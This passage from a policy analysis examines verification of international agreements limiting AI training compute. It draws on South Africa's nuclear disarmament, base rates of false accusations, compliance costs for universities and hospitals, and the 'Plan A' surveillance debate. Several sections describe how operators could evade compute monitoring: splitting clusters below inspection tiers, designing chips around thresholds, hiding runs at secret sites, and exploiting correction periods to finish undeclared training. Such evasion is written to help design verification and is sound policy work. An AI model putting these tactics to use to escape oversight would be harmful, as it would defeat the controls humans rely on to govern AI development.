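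Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives the figures. The plant had produced 370,643 kilograms of depleted uranium with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 percent. The standard deviation of that average was 0.071 percentage points, so two standard deviations came to

2 × 370,643 × 0.00071 ≈ 526 kilograms of uranium-235

Cochran inferred that the apparent gap was much smaller, roughly 88 to 105 kilograms, which was still nearly enough for two bombs of the type dropped on Hiroshima. Measurement error could easily explain a gap of that size, but with an error range of 526 kilograms, enough uranium for nine such bombs could have gone undetected. The uranium balance therefore could not establish whether South Africa had declared all its material.

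The inspectors cleared up most of the doubt by reconstructing how the plant had operated. Safeguards agreements required operators to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had kept them for 15. The records showed when each part of the plant had run and included electricity use from 1980 on. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews by the US national laboratory PNNL, the IAEA's enrichment specialist describes using these records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. The specialist finished the estimate before learning how much South Africa had declared.

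The inspectors also had to rule out forgery. According to another interview in the PNNL collection, the FBI and agencies from other countries tested samples of the paper and ink, and all arrived at the right dates. South African scientists explained the plant's unusual chemical losses, and the government let inspectors go anywhere at any time. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports 22 inspection missions and concludes that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

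#### Why the outcome differed from Iraq's

South Africa had also concealed a weapons program and destroyed records. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program only on March 24, 1993, a day after officials finished destroying most of its classified documents. Inspectors already suspected the program because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. Despite the destruction, the enrichment plant's operating records survived, as did log books for the completed weapons and some of the weapons' components, which inspectors could match to the log books by serial number. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections of both countries, gives as his first lesson in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been thoroughly analyzed.

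Politics also helped South Africa, which had broken no agreement with the IAEA and wanted to end its isolation. Iraq, by contrast, had lost a war and at first obstructed inspectors. Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, argued that voluntary openness works better than formal special inspections, which easily become confrontational. Even with this cooperation, it took until 2010 for the IAEA to formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

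Computing clusters would be harder to check than the South African plant. Inspectors there could sample the depleted uranium, which was still on site in about 600 cylinders, but chips keep no such trace of past work. South Africa's 15 years of records survived mostly by luck. A compute agreement that punished missing records would have to specify in advance which logs to keep and for how long.

### How many accusations would be false

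Even if most operators keep good records, false accusations can outnumber true ones because violators are likely to be rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose states declare 1,000 clusters, five of which have done forbidden training, and inspectors flag every cluster with a significant gap in its records. All five violators have such gaps, and so do 5 percent of the 995 honest operators:

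995 × 0.05 ≈ 50 innocent clusters flagged

Inspectors then have about 55 flagged clusters, and roughly one in eleven is a violator. Changing the assumptions changes this share a great deal.

| Assumptions | Innocent clusters flagged | Violators flagged | Violators among flagged clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 violators, gaps at 5% of honest clusters | 50 | 5 | 1 in 11 |
| Gaps at only 1% of honest clusters | 10 | 5 | 1 in 3 |
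| Gaps at 20% of honest clusters | 199 | 5 | 1 in 41 |
| 50 violators | 48 | 50 | about 1 in 2 |
| 1 violator | 50 | 1 | 1 in 51 |
| 5 violators, 3 of whom fake complete records | 50 | 2 | 1 in 26 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because someone who plans a violation has good reason to prepare convincing records, while an honest operator may be careless. The number of false alarms also grows with each accounting period. If every honest cluster had an independent 5 percent chance of a gap each quarter, about 185 of the 995 would be flagged at least once a year.

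A gap is useful evidence only if violators are more likely to have one than honest operators. In the starting case they are 20 times as likely (100 percent against 5 percent), so finding a gap raises the odds that a cluster is a violator from about 1 to 200 to about 1 to 10. In Iraq the ratio was close to one. A government that had secretly destroyed both its weapons and its records would have had much the same gaps in 2003 as one that had hidden the weapons. The gaps therefore should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether Iraq still had weapons, and the real grounds for suspicion were its past lies.

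A second, independent check can help more than a stricter presumption. If it cleared nine in ten of the innocent clusters and none of the violators, five innocent clusters and five violators would remain, so a flagged cluster would be about as likely to be guilty as innocent. The operating records served as this kind of check in South Africa. The second check has to use different evidence from the first, because an operator whose logs burned in a fire will fail every test that relies on logs.

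#### Weighing a missed violation against a false accusation

How strong the presumption should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged cluster is a violator, *M* the harm from a violation that goes unanswered, and *F* the harm a response does to an innocent operator. The response is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

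*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a missed violation costs 1,000 units. The table uses invented costs for three responses.

| Response | Cost if the operator is innocent | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demand records and inspect | 1 | 0.1% |
| Power the cluster off for three months | 100 | 9% |
| Impose severe sanctions or use force | 10,000 | 91% |

With one violator among eleven flagged clusters, *p* is about 9 percent. That is easily high enough to justify an inspection, roughly the break-even point for a shutdown, and far too low to justify force. This favors a presumption that gives inspectors access immediately and requires more evidence before each harsher step.

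People who believe that one hidden training run could end in human extinction would set *M* far higher. If *M* were 100,000 units, the break-even point would be 9 percent even for the use of force. This is the strongest argument for a harsh presumption, but the decision then depends almost entirely on an estimate of harm that states dispute. *F* can also include a war, as it did in Iraq.

The formula assumes that the response prevents the harm. If a violator has already copied a finished model to another site, powering off the original cluster may prevent very little of the harm, so a shutdown would need much stronger evidence than the table suggests. An inspection might at least show where the copy went.

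## What each rule costs civilian users, and how the cost can be lowered

Most owners of AI chips would never face an accusation, but many would still have to do work every year to comply with a declaration rule. A physics laboratory, for example, might have to file reports, admit foreign inspectors and keep records of computing jobs unrelated to AI training.

### Who would have to comply

| User | Capability-based rule | Use-based rule | Presumption for undocumented compute |
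|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | registers each large site | reports certain customers or training runs | needs evidence of what customers ran |
| University | registers clusters above the threshold | usually reports nothing | keeps logs of researchers' jobs |
| Weather or physics center | registers its machines | reports only large AI training runs | keeps job logs, which it often has already |
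| Hospital or bank | registers chips it owns, but not chips it rents | usually reports nothing | shows that it ran a service for patients or customers |
| Military or intelligence site | reveals its location and capacity | reveals its work, unless exempt | reveals its work or accepts the presumption |

There seems to be no complete public count of clusters above the various thresholds, though the largest are fairly easy to list. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 550,000 chips deployed in the Colossus 2 cluster of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, equivalent to more than a million H100s. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, plans a machine called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, Solstice would have more than twice the threshold capacity in the 2024 American draft, even if scientists used it only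 for physics.

Far more owners would have to comply with a low threshold. The limit in the MIRI draft is 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in mid-2025, an amount many university departments and medium-sized companies can afford. Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024, nearly 19 times that limit.

### Paperwork

BIS estimated in the Federal Register that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying with its 2024 draft rule. Divided among 15 companies, the most it expected, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. A company with nothing new to report could send a short notice saying so, and if it no longer exceeded the thresholds, it could stop after seven of these quarterly notices.

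These companies can easily spare the time. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading machine in March 2025 contained about $7 billion of hardware. Much of the work would presumably have been answering BIS's questions about models, security and safety tests, the kind of detail a use-based rule requires.

Chemical declarations take much less time. When the Commerce Department revised its rules under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it estimated 2.5 hours for a Schedule 3 declaration, 5.3 for unlisted chemicals and 11.9 for Schedule 2, where companies must also explain what each chemical is for. If registering a cluster took 12 hours a year and 10,000 owners had to do it, the total would be 120,000 hours, 24 times BIS's figure. But at $100 an hour, each owner would spend only $1,200 a year, about 0.2 percent of the price of 16 H100s. A capability-based rule would thus apply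 to many more owners than a use-based rule but require much less from each.

Europe already has a capacity trigger for data centers. Since 2024, operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report their energy performance each year, regardless of what the equipment is used for. At about one kilowatt per H100, including cooling and other equipment, the threshold is roughly 500 chips. Many operators did not report in the first round. They can add up their installed power from equipment lists, but they must also report figures such as water use and reused heat, which some had never measured. Operators who rent out space may also need their tenants' help. Even with a simple trigger, the report can be difficult to complete if officials ask for too much.

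### Secrets, delays and shutdowns

A register entry informs competitors and could help a thief or an enemy air force choose a target. A use-based declaration reveals more about the business, such as the size of an unannounced model or the names of a cloud provider's customers.

A presumption about undocumented compute would also create a problem for hospitals and banks. Privacy law often requires them to delete personal data they no longer need, but inspectors cannot rerun a job if its inputs, such as patients' questions, have been deleted. Operators that delete more data to protect their users would therefore find it harder to show what their chips did.

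Delays affect owners even when nobody suspects them of anything. Under the MIRI draft's rule on chip transfers, a hospital would have to wait at least two weeks to replace a server. It might also have to move its chips, since covered clusters must be in declared facilities. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, which contains the notes to the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids recommending that these facilities be far from cities, partly because data centers are often near cities already. Allowing nearby facilities would spare many universities and hospitals a longer move.

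A shutdown costs far more than any of this. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, turning off the 10,000-chip weather cluster for 90 days would waste

10,000 × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $43 million

of computing, about 1,300 times what 333 hours of paperwork would cost at $100 an hour. The public would also lose whatever the cluster did for it. The power to shut down clusters during a dispute is therefore a much greater threat to honest owners than the duty to declare them.

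### The surveillance dispute over Plan A

People disagree most about surveillance, and in July 2026 they argued at length about a plan that combines capability-based and use-based triggers. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The announcement, *AI 2040*, presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction.

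The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, lists the plan's main duties in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*:

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers do the same, and need permission to resell chips.
- Data centers that host the chips register and show inspectors that they are secure against cyberattack.
- Data centers that train AI also publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and let others verify that they are running the code they claim.
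- The chips eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt their work.

The duty to register depends on the hardware, while the heavier duties depend on training. Under the plan described in *Introducing Plan A*, each of the two governments would also have to move existing chips to licensed data centers that the other can audit. Alexander reports the project's estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of these chips, mostly by looking for huge buildings and following sales records.

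The plan's supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, separates inference data centers, which may run only approved models, from research data centers, which may train new models but have nearly all their code and experiments made public. Everyday uses of AI, such as legal or medical advice, could run with "zero data retention", meaning the company stores no record of the conversation. But this full privacy would apply only to models behind the frontier.

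#### The objections

Critics object mainly to what governments could do with this access. Ramez Naam, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, wrote that the proposals "violate at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect Americans' free speech and bar unreasonable searches. Naam accepted that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but called the result "a recipe for authoritarianism".

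Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected to the network taps that would monitor data centers. He argued that the system is "basically designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse" (quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*).

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the most specific objection, which concerns inference. It argues that if people come to use AI for nearly everything, taps that expose their requests as readable text would make it "technically trivial" for a government to watch almost everything they do. According to the critique, the plan caps fully private inference at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about a millionth of the total it allows. Another 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means storing only a random share of conversations, and 100 billion with no such protection.

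#### The replies

Alexander compares the plan to American controls on potentially addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies that handle these medicines register, accept inspections and protect their stock, and hardly anyone considers this a dystopia. Chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them. Alexander expects the rules to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and to raise prices by perhaps a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year, so a 5 percent increase would offset roughly seven weeks of that decline.

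Alexander also points out that few of Plan A's critics had complained about the customer checks in the January 2026 chip rule.

This is a convincing defense of registration. A government can know that a university owns 300 chips without knowing what anyone there is reading or writing. But the comparison with medicines is less reassuring for users than for factories, since Alexander concedes that those controls cause doctors and patients a lot of aggravation, including missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. Small laboratories could have similar trouble if chip sellers decided their orders weren't worth the paperwork.

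The reply also leaves the objection about inference largely unanswered, because that objection concerns the data the chips process. Plan A's answer to Krier was that the US government can already look inside data centers if it wants to, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see what it sees. This could help expose a government that abused AI in secret, but it would not reassure a patient who did not want any government to read a medical question.

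A co-author of Plan A replied below the critique that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan would still work with a much larger share of private inference. Most of the intrusion critics fear may therefore be unnecessary for verification. The taps Cankaya describes send the verifier only hashes, and confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. The remaining risk is that a government could later replace the taps with ones that copy everything. Frequent inspections by a rival state might catch such a change, but not if both governments wanted it.

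Some of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, suggested agreeing in advance on events that would justify strict controls, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Civilian users would then avoid the controls if AI turned out to be less disruptive than the plan assumes. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honor the agreement, because people have ignored earlier warning signs. Later, in November 2026, the AI Futures Project promoted a smaller measure, calling verified disclosures of how compute is allocated a promising first step.

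### Ways to lower the cost

#### Size tiers

Small owners could file a short form once a year, while the largest accepted continuous monitoring. The time a forbidden run takes gives a reasonable basis for setting the tiers. On MIRI's assumptions, the largest cluster that could not finish a run of 10^24 FLOP between two annual visits has

281,000 chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 32 chips

The figure rises to about 385 with monthly visits. Larger clusters would need more frequent checks or equipment that records what happens between checks.

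A developer could exploit tiers by keeping each cluster just below a boundary. For example, a developer with 30 chips at each of 40 sites would have 1,200 chips but receive only annual visits. If small owners still have to register, officials can add up the chips that each company controls, but they may not notice the combined total if the sites belong to different companies that cooperate in secret.

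Like any fixed threshold, tiers also go out of date. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computing used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade, so a boundary meant to cover only frontier developers would need frequent revision.

#### Excluding chips unsuited to training

A rule could exempt phones, laptops and other hardware poorly suited to training, as Plan A mostly does. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could link together in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would consider limiting production with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI. Hobbyists who build powerful home computers dislike both ideas, and it is not clear how a chip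 could handle graphics well while blocking similar arithmetic for AI.

Manufacturers can also design chips to fall just outside any technical definition. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reports that companies had legally shipped over a million chips to China that skirted the American limits, including Nvidia's H20. The H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision but more memory, 96 gigabytes in its original version. If a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents measured only speed, an owner could hold 106 H20s without reaching it. The memory limit that MIRI added in 2026 reduces this to 13. An exclusion is therefore safer if it requires chips to be poor at training in several ways, and if officials can withdraw it when developers find a way around those weaknesses.

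#### Exemptions for whole sectors

Exempting hospitals, weather services and physics laboratories would be popular and simple to explain. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to preserve access to current, beneficial uses of AI, and the MIRI draft lists medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations as possible exceptions to its training limits. Exempting safety evaluations would also remove a reason for developers to test less, since the computing would not count toward a threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose accounting standards in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* partly to avoid such disincentives, but they warn that ambiguous accounting rules create loopholes.

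The weather dispute shows how badly a sector exemption from registration could fail. Both of the cluster's users would have been exempt, so its chips would have stayed off the register throughout. A government that wanted to hide training would benefit most from the exemption, since it could assign a cluster to a hospital on paper. It would be safer to keep civilian owners on the register and exempt them from fees and routine visits as long as their hardware and network stay the same.

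#### Separate checks for sensitive sites

Inspectors do not have to see everything at a military or intelligence site. During challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. Inspectors could still count chips with sensitive equipment covered, but logging off the computers would hide what they need to see to check how the computers are used.

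*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a state could use mechanisms on chips to confirm their location remotely, which is less intrusive than admitting inspectors. This suits a register, but a chip whose location is confirmed can still be used to train a forbidden model. Older chips may also lack the mechanism.

Under any method, a state that wanted to cheat would do it where inspectors see least. An agency that kept 5,000 H100s for breaking codes could run them at 40 percent utilization and do about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter, 15 times the MIRI limit. An agreement could cap the number of chips at such sites, but a cap low enough to prevent a forbidden run would leave the agency with only a few hundred.

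Better equipment would make this compromise easier to accept. Harack and colleagues argue that investing in verification now can reduce both security concerns and later costs. Until inspectors have equipment that both sides trust, governments will probably insist on some exemption for their most secret work, and other governments will have to decide how much hidden capacity they can tolerate.

#### Confidential filing

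Keeping declarations confidential protects trade secrets without hindering the regulator much. The 2024 American draft relied on a law that forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. The European energy rules also keep figures for individual data centers confidential, and only totals are published.

Keeping declarations confidential means that fewer people can notice a false entry. An engineer who knows that a site has 20,000 chips cannot object to an entry of 12,000 if only a few officials can read it. Publishing each country's total would let outsiders compare it with estimates of chip sales without revealing much about any one company. Confidentiality also protects owners less under a treaty, because the states that receive the declarations may be the ones they most want to keep secrets from.

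Plan A prefers the opposite approach for research data centers, because public logs would make cheating harder and allow outside experts to check safety claims. It accepts that many advances in AI algorithms would leak as a result, about 67 percent by its own rough estimate. The estimate falls to about 47 percent if researchers and auditors worked inside a secure area and released only edited reports, and to about 14 percent if nobody could leave. Leaked advances would help any secret project that the agreement had failed to find.

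#### Time to correct mistakes

Honest owners will make many mistakes, and accusations based on those mistakes could easily outnumber real violations. The 2024 draft gave companies 14 days to complete a deficient report after BIS pointed out the problem, and another 14 if the new version was still incomplete. A similar period would let a university correct a miscopied serial number without being penalized.

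Two weeks is also long enough to finish a forbidden training run on a fairly small cluster. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need

702,000 chip-hours ÷ 336 hours ≈ 2,100 H100s

Owners should have time to correct a mistake in a report before they face a penalty, but inspectors should have access at once. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could file an incomplete report on purpose and use the correction period to finish an undeclared run or to invent records for one it had already completed. Inspectors need to copy any remaining job logs on the first day, before anyone can alter them.
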